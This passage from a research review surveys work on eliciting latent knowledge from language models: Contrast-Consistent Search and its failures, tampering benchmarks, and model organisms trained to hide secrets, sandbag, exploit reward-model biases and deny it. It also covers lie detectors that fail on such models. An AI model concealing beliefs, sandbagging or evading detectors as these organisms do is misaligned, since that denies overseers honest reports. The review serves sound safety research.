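Christiano and colleagues studied theoretically what a predictor knows. A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) published the first prominent experiments on the question in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wrote that ELK treats it as a worst-case theoretical problem, while they treated it as an empirical problem that can be approached with current models. One of the four authors, Jacob Steinhardt, had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research in 2016, and the group thanked Christiano for discussions.

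Training on human text or ratings can teach a model falsehoods. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (Burns et al., 2022) therefore searches a model's activations for truth without labels, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

In Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), researchers take a set of yes-or-no questions and write out each one twice, once with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, but the method uses no label showing which. The researchers run both texts through the model and record its activations at the end of each.

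The two sets of activations differ partly because the texts end in different words. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one activation averages 5 over the "Yes" texts and 1 over the "No" texts. If it is 5.4 for "Yes" and 0.7 for "No" on the question about cats, subtraction leaves 0.4 and −0.3. This removes the large gap due to the last word and keeps how this question differs from the others.

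A probe then turns each text's adjusted activations into a number between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be its output for the "Yes" text and $q$ its output for the "No" text. They are meant to be the probabilities that each text is true. Training chooses the weights that minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$\big(p-(1-q)\big)^2+\min(p,q)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is near 0.

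| $p$ | $q$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that always gave 0.5 would have a perfect score without the second term, and one that always gave 0 would have a perfect score without the first. The probe's answer to a question depends on the average of $p$ and $1-q$, which is 0.85 in the first row, so the answer is "Yes".

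The second row reverses this answer and has the same loss, so the method divides statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues compared both readings with the correct answers and reported the better one, so a probe with 40% accuracy scores 60% and no probe can score below chance. They described a way to choose between the readings without labels, using statements joined by "and", but did not use it in their main tests.

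### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, logical inference, story completion, reading questions and common sense. They compared CCS with asking the model directly and with a probe trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking, then adjusting so that each answer comes up half the time | 67.2% |
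| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

The averages exclude the model T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was four points more accurate than the stronger way of asking, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the labelled probe. It did slightly worse than asking on one model, RoBERTa. Its accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as the accuracy of asking did. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other tasks, so it was detecting something more general than the sentiment of reviews.

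In the experiment closest to ELK, the researchers tried to make the models give false answers by putting several wrongly answered questions before each real one, expecting the models to continue the pattern. Most models resisted this. In UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that UnifiedQA knew the right answers but gave wrong ones, or that the unfamiliar format confused it, since a footnote reports that models behaved similarly when the preceding answers were correct.

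These figures are now mainly of historical interest. One of the models, T5, had 11 billion parameters, whereas *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on models with up to a trillion. Burns and colleagues had no models that actively deceived anyone, and suggested that others build some as a stress test. The idea of looking for truth by its logical structure has lasted, and so have the objections to it.

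### Telling a model's beliefs from a person's

A human simulator satisfies the CCS loss as easily as a direct translator does, because a person who is 90% sure that the diamond is in the vault is about 10% sure that it is not. This is an obvious problem for using CCS to solve ELK. Christiano and colleagues had considered a much more demanding check, which compared answers across many different plans. Their bad reporter had to adjust its answers to pass that check, but it would not need to adjust them to satisfy CCS.

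In a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* (2022), Burns said the experiments did not show that anyone could separate what a model believes from what a person would say. He suspected that the models of the time represented, roughly, only what a person would say, but he expected much stronger models to represent both. He proposed finding all the features that behave like truth and then working out which is which. A search could find one feature, then look for another that also has a low loss but is not correlated with the first, and so on. Burns guessed that there would be few. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to pick one out of eight candidates, and ten are enough for 1,024.

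He would choose between the last two by using questions that no person can answer. On these questions, the feature for what a person would say should stay near 0.5, while the feature for the model's own belief should be near 0 or 1. He credits this idea to Beth Barnes.

The 2021 report describes a reporter that shares a person's concepts but reasons better. It would pass this test because it can be confident about many questions that real people cannot answer. The test would therefore mistake the reporter's answers for the model's own beliefs, even though the reporter misses tampering that lies outside those concepts. Burns would presumably reply that a network has little reason to compute the opinion of an ideally clever person, since that rarely helps to predict text. That is a sensible assumption about real networks, but it does not meet the worst-case standard.

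A commenter on Burns's post argued that the difficulty depends on how simply a model represents truth, not on whether labels are available. If truth is a simple direction in the model's activations, answering honestly is simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, and a labelled probe with a simplicity penalty should find that direction too. If the representation is complicated, both the labelled and unlabelled methods are likely to fail. The relative complexity of honest and cheating strategies also decided many rounds of the builder-breaker game.

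### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a great many features fit the loss perfectly. The team worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, and one of its members, Vikrant Varma, had entered the ELK contest. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. If a probe gives $p=h$ and $q=1-h$, the loss is

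$$\big(h-(1-(1-h))\big)^2+\min(h,1-h)^2=0.$$

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that one can change a probe's answers to any set of questions without changing its loss, if the loss treats high and low probabilities alike.

The proofs do not establish that training finds such probes, or even that a linear probe can express them. A commenter on Burns's post had given an example where a linear probe can express them. Suppose a network stores three unrelated facts along three separate directions, with +1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. A probe can weight each direction by +1 or −1, giving $2^3=8$ combinations. All eight are perfectly consistent, but only one matches the truth. With 100 facts there are $2^{100}$ combinations. The commenter doubted that real networks store facts this neatly, but thought they might store them in groups, such as claims that one political party believes.

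Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the methods find in practice. They had the model classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With the ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler methods classified the reviews well. With the extra word, their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. The simpler methods instead separated the prompts by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Successful and unsuccessful runs of CCS differed only in their random starting point.

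A second experiment replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was this clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

In a third experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic and always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt showed her earlier answers but not her answer to the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer, although the activations also showed signs of Alice's view.

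In all the experiments, a probe trained with labels still worked well. The activations contained the information, but the methods without labels could not reliably select it.

The consistency requirement also contributed less to CCS's performance than its designers had thought. One of the simpler methods ignores it and finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most. Scott Emmons calculated from the 2022 results that this method was 97–98% as effective as CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two gave similar answers. Most of CCS's performance probably came from writing out each question with both answers.

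Farquhar and colleagues also rejected Burns's hope that there would be few consistent features to choose from. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent.

### A different obstacle from the one on paper

The ELK report's human simulator is dangerous because it fits the labels and may be simpler or faster than the direct translator. The search picked out "Banana" for the cruder reason that it was the most prominent difference between the prompts. The builder-breaker game had concentrated on sophisticated ways for a reporter to cheat, but the search went wrong without any of them.

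The Alice experiments seem closer to the human-simulator counterexample, because the probe reports somebody's opinion instead of the facts. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film-review experiment the probe may only detect whether the same word appears twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the answer. The experiment on companies is harder to explain that way, since Alice had not yet given an opinion on the final text, and it is the best evidence in this work that a probe can pick up a simulated person's view. Still, Alice was a character in the prompt, whereas the human simulator imitates the model's supervisors, and nobody had hidden anything from the supervisors in these experiments.

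None of these experiments tests the assumption that simulating a person is easier than translating. People know the answers to nearly all the questions in the datasets, so the true answer is almost always the one an informed person would give. Labelled probes work, which is mild evidence that networks represent ordinary truths simply, and that would make a translator for such questions short. The experiments provide no new evidence for cases where people could not check the facts.

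The experimenters drew the more definite lesson that consistency alone would not determine the truth, as Christiano and colleagues had already suspected. The theoretical counterexample had led to the right conclusion, but it had not predicted which problem would appear first.

### Whether a network has beliefs at all

In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported that a probe trained on plain statements like "Paris is in France" did not generalise to negations like "Paris is not in France". They also found that CCS sometimes picked up features unrelated to truth, and argued that a search for consistency is not guaranteed to find truth.

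*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the first objection. It suggests that whether a probe generalises depends more on the language model than on the probe. It proposes training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on negated ones, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. If the suggestion is right, better models would partly remove the objection.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) offers a reason for such failures. It rewrites the goal of CCS as a linear problem that can be solved directly, and confirms an earlier finding that models encode truth together with polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). Suppose one activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another does the same for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. The two are identical on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on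 those may rely on the second and get every negated statement wrong. Training on both kinds of statement would remove this particular problem.

The second objection concerns when a representation found by a probe counts as a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann thought the usual arguments that language models lack beliefs were weak and that the question was empirical. In 2024 they proposed four standards for calling an internal representation a belief: it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. CCS checks one small part of coherence. The standard of use resembles the ELK report's requirement that tracking a fact must be part of why the predictor forecasts well, and accuracy on a test set cannot show that a representation meets it.

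Farquhar and colleagues mostly set the philosophy aside. For them it is enough that something in a model's weights causes consistently successful predictions and that people would like access to it. Burns was similarly pragmatic, and cared whether it would be fine to act as though a model's answers were true. But he also named a problem that this pragmatism does not remove, which is that a model might know a great deal without ever connecting it to sentences. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, evaluates positions very well but has no words for them. CCS requires the model to work out whether each sentence it is given is true.

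Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the word "honest" a formal meaning without settling the philosophical dispute. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model $\mathcal{M}^A$, a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached. Given what the agent observes, $o$, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if, for every other value $\hat{y}$,

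$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y \mid o)\ \geq\ \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y}\mid o).$$

By this definition, a weather system that gives sunshine a 60% chance and answers "sunny" is honest even if it is raining. The definition is clear, but it assumes that the agent has a model $\mathcal{M}^A$ of the environment and that this model has the same variables as the real environment. Ontology identification is about cases where the variables differ, and Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be in those cases. An experimenter also has no direct way to read $\mathcal{M}^A$ from a network's activations.

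### From CCS to unsupervised elicitation

EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, made ELK one of its projects. On its project page, the group credits ARC with identifying the problem and describes its own work as building on CCS. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) used models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts and reported finding knowledge that persisted in their activations.

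Later researchers also looked for truth in models' outputs. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. For small training sets, this worked as well as training on the correct labels.

One of its tests comes close to the situation ELK describes, because the models were far better than people at the task. Five annotators labelled 100 test examples, and their labels were perfectly consistent but right only about 60% of the time. Prompting a model with these labels failed to bring out what it could do.

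The method fails when the wanted answer is not prominent in the model's representation of the task. To show this, the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better, so it had no way to infer their preference. This limit is reasonable for a method meant to recover information already in the model, but it also means that the user gets the model's most natural reading of a question, which may not be the intended one.

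In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most prominent feature, about half of the examples were true, and every question had an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and ran CCS and other methods on them, including probes trained on labelled easy questions.

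In one experiment, researchers took right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and altered one of each pair at random, by adding a character who agreed with it, adding punctuation or changing the tense. The more prominent the alteration, the worse the label-free methods did. In another, they asked the model either whether a political statement was correct or which side it favoured. Most methods found the political leaning in both cases, which is the "Banana" problem with a feature that occurs in real data.

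The second used sets of computer commands in which 99% or all of the training examples were safe. This is a serious problem for CCS because, if every example is safe, "No" is always the true answer to "Is this suspicious?", so truth coincides with the last word of the text, and subtracting the averages removes both. A forum post had reported in August 2023 that such imbalance impairs CCS. The imbalance matters in practice because people would want to use these methods to look for rare failures.

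The third mixed mathematics with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would give confident answers on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the politics. The CCS loss does not encourage this difference, because its second term rewards confidence on every question.

No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled easy questions to the unlabelled hard ones, helped only in part. The tests used language models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they do not settle how the largest current models would behave. They do show that prominent features other than truth can make these methods fail on tasks much less artificial than the film reviews.

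The problem of Alice also appears in work on lie detection. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the characters' false claims or follow the characters' beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. Cooney similarly found that every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models merely prompted to lie.

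## Test models trained to hide what they know

People want elicitation methods for questions they cannot answer themselves, but on those questions nobody can tell whether a method works. If a model denies a claim while a probe indicates that the model believes it, an outsider cannot tell which is right. Experimenters therefore build a dataset or model with a hidden fact that they know, withhold the fact from the method, and count how often the method recovers it. A model deliberately trained to have a known fault is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals.

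### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest copy of the SmartVault. Each item in its main dataset is a short Python program that creates a vault, a list containing a Diamond object. The program runs code for a protector and code for a robber, which may take the diamond out, add decoys or overwrite the functions that describe the vault. It then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should include the word "Diamond".

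These measurements serve as the cameras. In one program, the protector replaces the functions that report shine and contents, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. All three measurements come out as if the diamond were still there.

A language model, the predictor, first learns to predict the measurements from the text of the program. The task is to turn it into a classifier for whether the diamond is in the vault. Roger and colleagues provide 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never produce a misleading set of measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones that also use harder actions. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements look good and the diamond is there, and in another 10% they all look good but the diamond is gone. A method can use every program and measurement, but the experimenters keep the diamond's true status in the untrusted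 programs for scoring.

The score uses only programs whose measurements all look good. If $s(x)$ is the value a classifier gives to program $x$, the score is

$$\Pr\big(s(x_{\text{safe}}) > s(x_{\text{tampered}})\big)$$

for a randomly chosen program of each kind. This is a case of a standard measure called AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. A human simulator would see three good measurements either way, so it would score about 0.5.

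The simplest method trains only on the trusted programs, in the hope that the model learns about the diamond instead of the printed results. Better methods also use the untrusted programs. One relies on the fact that tampering often fakes only some of the measurements. If the hardness looks right and the shine does not, tampering is likely, and this disagreement can be detected without knowing the truth. A probe can be trained to distinguish these inconsistent programs from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also react to tampering that faked every measurement. Another method removes the direction in the activations that tracks whether all the measurements look good, then trains a probe on what remains.

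Christiano helped design the probe for inconsistent measurements, and Jacob Steinhardt's ideas led to the method that removes a direction. The use of several measurements follows ARC's suggestion that sensors agree for a different reason when someone has tampered with them. Roger and colleagues describe their results as the first experiments to exploit this structure, so here a theoretical idea affected what experimenters built.

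Four methods beat the simple ones on the vault programs, but Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how well these methods did. They write in their discussion of results that no method comes close to a probe trained on the true labels, but in their summary they write that four methods nearly match it.

They also tested the methods on three other datasets. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and sometimes forges the bank's records instead. The probe for inconsistent measurements did best on these stories but was far behind a probe trained on true labels, which was almost perfect. On the dataset about whether a program is correct, no method beat the simple ones. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, and it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

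Part of that failure comes from a weak predictor, since a method can't elicit what the model never worked out. The model predicted individual measurements with an AUROC of 0.97 on the vault programs but only 0.77 on the program correctness data. Those data also lack the cases the best probe relies on, in which a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence.

Roger and colleagues chose tampering partly because they expected detecting it to be easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge. That is a sensible place to start, but their vault leaves out the search that made the original SmartVault dangerous. In their version, people wrote the tampering actions by hand and a generator combined them at random. The SmartVault system searches for the plan with the best-looking forecast, so it would favour tampering that the detector misses. Roger and colleagues list this kind of optimisation as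 future work.

### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

Roger and colleagues hoped that the vault predictor would have to work out where the diamond was in order to predict the measurements, but they had not planted this knowledge and had no simple way to confirm that the model had it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* points out this weakness and offers an alternative. Alex Mallen and three co-authors fine-tuned language models (gave them a little further training) to answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appears.

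The mistakes are systematic ones that a person might plausibly make. For addition, Bob accepts a total whose first digit is one too high. If the prompt contains 37 + 21 = 68, the model should answer "true" for Bob and "false" for Alice. For questions about whether one sentence implies another, Bob's answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". Mallen and colleagues made 12 datasets of this kind and trained eight base models on each, producing 96 quirky models.

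They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, using the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset. The true answer and the model's answer match on Alice's questions, so a probe could learn to detect either, but they differ on Bob's. This reproduces the tie between the honest and dishonest reporters in a form that researchers can score, although the dishonest reporter here copies the model's output instead of a person's opinion.

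The results use a measure of how much of the gap between Bob and Alice a probe recovers. Let $a$ be the probe's AUROC on Bob's hard questions. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The share recovered is

$$\frac{a - a_{\text{floor}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The best method used labels and, like CCS, read the activations for each question paired with each of its two answers. It reached 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. These figures imply a floor of about 0.55. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

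Probes on the middle layers of a network usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Someone probing an unfamiliar model would therefore have to choose a layer without knowing the answers. Mallen and colleagues proposed picking the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its training questions as at the best layer. CCS and a similar label-free method seldom followed Bob's answers, but they were less accurate to begin with, and they got substantially worse when trained on both easy and hard questions, as their designers intended them to be.

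Mallen and colleagues also tried a version of mechanistic anomaly detection. They ran probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to the outputs, and measured how far a new question fell from its centre. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94 across the supervised probes (the abstract gives 0.95). A detector could do this partly by reacting to the name, because Bob and false answers always occur together. But detection was almost perfect mainly on datasets where the model had learned to behave differently for Bob, so the name is probably not the whole explanation.

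### Secrets that a model uses and denies

A quirky model gives a wrong answer whenever a particular name appears in its prompt. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, October 2025) released three families of models that come closer to concealment because they act on a fact and deny knowing it.

Models in one family play a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never state it. Each model in the second family has learned that the user is a woman or that the user is a man, and gives advice to match but denies knowing the user's gender. Models in the third family follow an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it. Cywiński and colleagues checked that each model could use its secret on new tasks about as well as an ordinary model given the secret in its prompt.

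A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. Sometimes it received only a question and the tested model's reply, and sometimes it also received the output of an elicitation method. Some methods used the tested model's internal activations. The logit lens, for example, converts the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Other methods, called black-box methods, used only the text sent to the model and its replies.

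When the auditor had ordinary conversations, readings from inside the model usually helped it. The same readings from a model without the secret did not help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the best black-box methods did better than methods that used the model's internals. They let the auditor identify the user's gender or the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, but almost no method worked on the secret word.

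Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker readings to the fact that a model can refuse to reveal its secret word without representing the word internally, which leaves little to read in the activations. The SmartVault does not have quite the same problem, because the predictor has to account for tampering to forecast the video. An auditor should therefore take readings while a model is doing work that depends on the secret.

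A planted secret can easily become too obvious, as it did in the first version of the experiment. The guessing-game and gender models had learned from a few hundred examples, nearly all about the secret. This shifted the models' activations towards it and made the methods that looked inside the guessing-game models unrealistically good. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data and reported the new, lower results.

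### Training a network to read activations

The reporter in the 2021 problem answers questions in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do the same. These activation oracles take another model's activations as part of their input, along with a plain-English question about them.

Karvonen and colleagues write a prompt with placeholder words and add the activations at those positions. If $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the activation it should read, the oracle continues with

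$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $\lVert v \rVert$ is the magnitude of the vector $v$, so the formula scales the added activation to the same magnitude as the oracle's own, whichever layer the added activation came from. The rest of the network then processes the result like any other input.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, it answers questions about the instructions another model was following, such as the tone they specified. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. The third task needs no human labels because the original text contains the answers.

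The oracles were not trained on activations from any model with a secret. They still found the encoded instruction in Cywiński and colleagues' models 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. They found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. That is a large improvement, but an oracle that is wrong four times in five is not much use for auditing a model unless people can tell which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and were not trained to express uncertainty.

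An oracle might also do well by reconstructing the model's input text and answering from that. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food, and then gave each model only a person's name, so that the facts were in the weights but not in the text. The oracles recovered some of these facts, but not many. Those for openly available models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% before training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

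The oracles make less progress on the ELK problem than their interface suggests. People or the text could supply the answers to all the training questions, so an oracle that learned to report what a well-informed reader would conclude would score as well in training as one that translated the activations faithfully. In the tests with secrets, real oracles generalise somewhat beyond what such a reader could conclude, at least when the secret is one word or one instruction.

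### An honest persona inside the model

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) build the reporter into the model it reports on. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. It stays off while the model answers a user, so it cannot affect the answer. They then switch it on and ask the model to review what it just did and end the review with "pass" or "fail".

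The training reviews had to be better informed than any reader of the answer could be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one likely to cause bad behaviour. For example, a task might ask for a review of a user's essay, with biased instructions to avoid upsetting people. Claude then saw the model's answers under both sets and wrote the reviews knowing which was which. After filtering, 28,321 examples on 11 topics remained.

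The main test used a model organism that Anthropic designed and other researchers replicated. It was a 70-billion-parameter model trained to exploit invented biases in the system that scored it, such as a preference for responses that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. The training reviews contained none of these biases.

| Who reviewed the answers | Bad answers flagged | Good answers cleared | Average |
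|---|---|---|---|
| The model organism itself | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| The original model, as an outside reader | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model organism with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues summarise this as 96% accuracy against near 0%, which compares an average over all answers with a figure for bad answers only. The improvement is from 50% to 96% over all answers, or from 0% to 96.6% over bad answers only. The outside reader also caught almost half of the bad answers, contrary to the paper's claim that they were invisible from outside. The table gives the best of several review prompts, and the researchers trained each version only once.

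The written reviews are better evidence that the persona uses what the model knows. Some explain that an answer mentions population figures because the scoring system rewards them, and many name a fictional study that exists only in the organism's training. A reader who saw only the answers could not have known about either.

Even so, it is unclear how directly the persona reads the model's state. In the most accurate version, the adapter is also on while the model rereads its answer, which slightly changes the activations. When Dietz and colleagues kept the adapter off during the rereading, so that the persona had exactly the original activations, the average fell to 85–87%. They think switching the adapter on earlier may help because the adapter can learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour.

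They also warn that if an outside reviewer could have written the training reviews, the easiest strategy is to learn to imitate that reviewer, which is the human simulator problem. Their remedy resembles the proposal in which a trusted person operates the vault and then labels the results, and the breaker's objection to that proposal applies here too. A persona could learn to imitate a reviewer who has seen both sets of instructions, and would then miss whatever that reviewer would miss.

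The honest persona was very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model knows when it is flattering someone but may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, the persona may have nothing to disclose. The 2021 report left this question about knowledge open.

### Whether the test models believe anything different

A model trained to deny something may not believe the thing it denies. Training a model to claim that the sky is green might leave it believing that the sky is blue, but it might also convince the model that the sky is green, or only teach it to say so. Cooney, working with David Africa and Geoffrey Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to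 be hiding. A lie detector may therefore fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

In June 2026 the institute published its own set of 13 organisms, built on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some assume the user is a particular gender. Others invent citations, promote themselves over rival models, or deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English. They discuss the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, but deny it in their answers.

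That reasoning might be a performance the models learned in training, so the team also tested whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data. One task asked for a French translation of a first-person sentence, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. On tasks like this, the gender models acted on the planted belief 60% of the time with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. An earlier model from Cywiński and colleagues, which should have believed that the user was a woman, assumed a man 23% of the time. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

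Cooney tested four detectors. The first is another AI that reads the model's reasoning and answer and judges whether the model lied. The second is a probe trained on the activations of models told to be honest or to deceive. The third, called Did-You-Lie, asks the model whether its last message was a lie and runs a probe on the activations at its reply. The fourth asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how likely it is to answer "yes" to each.

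When prompts asked models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Results were very different on the test models trained to hide what they know. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
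|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-or-deceptive probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The figures are medians, and those for prompted lies come from the same Qwen models before the extra training. AUROC falls less than balanced accuracy for the two probes, so they still tend to rank lies above honest answers, but their thresholds are no longer in the right place. Better thresholds would recover some of the loss, though someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to set them without knowing which answers were lies.

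Training a model to lie explains only part of the drop. The honest-or-deceptive probe and the unrelated questions also did badly when Cooney prompted ordinary models to keep the secret about gender, so they seem to struggle with that kind of secret. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training lowered its score on the trained models.

The AI judge did best on the trained organisms, scoring 0.82, but this is partly an artefact because the researchers had kept only examples where the hidden belief was visible in the written reasoning, which the judge reads.

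Cooney distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that they could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has goal G. A safety argument might depend on such a claim. Cooney concludes that current methods are far from this. Even on prompted lies, the best detector that read only one layer of GLM 5.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91, which Cooney considers too low. The weak hope, that a detector could be one useful tool among several for auditing a model, remains plausible. The detection results may still be optimistic, because nobody had trained the test models to evade the detectors.

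### The case against planted secrets

All of these organisms hide something that a person chose and can describe in a sentence. The institute's researchers began each organism with a plain-English description of what it should do and hide. The hardest cases in the 2021 report instead involve a hypothetical predictor with no compact representation of diamonds or robbers, for which a faithful translation would be longer than a model of what people believe. In a language model, the concept "female" or "moon" was probably easy to locate in the activations before anyone trained the model to hide it.

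The way researchers build the models makes this worse. They usually take a model that has already learned human concepts from human text and change it slightly, often with a small adapter. Mallen and colleagues found that their probes recovered more of the gap when they fine-tuned with an adapter than when they fine-tuned every weight. A small change seems to leave the original knowledge in place and mainly affect how the model uses it. A probe that finds this knowledge has succeeded in the kind of case where ARC expected the direct translator to be simple.

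Cooney identifies a related circularity. To show that an organism is lying, its makers have to show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. The test therefore leaves out any lies that nobody can detect. The institute addressed this by making the belief visible in the written reasoning and testing detectors that do not read that reasoning. This works as long as the lies revealed by the reasoning resemble the undetectable ones in other ways.

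There is still a good case for planted secrets. The first difficulty in the 2021 problem, that an honest reporter and a dishonest one fit the same training data, doesn't depend on strange concepts. Even if a predictor had exactly the same concepts as its owner, its reporter could still repeat what the camera shows. The vault programs and Bob's mistakes test for this directly. If a method cannot find out whether a model thinks its user is a woman, nobody should rely on it to find something stranger. This is why the drop in the institute's results is informative.

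The secrets that matter most in practice may also be ones people have words for. A model that cheats on a test and hides the cheating, for example, has learned about cheating from human text. Cooney argues that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many different situations, so that it can pursue the goal consistently without anyone noticing. A goal like that would be easier to look for than a scattered collection of unfamiliar facts. But the argument depends on future systems continuing to think largely in concepts they learned from people, and that can't be assumed under the worst-case standard.

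The objection therefore limits what a success on these tests can show much more than it limits what a failure can show. A high score on planted secrets is a reason to try a method on something harder, but it isn't evidence that the method would work on a predictor that represents the world in its own concepts.

### What a test of ontology mismatch would need

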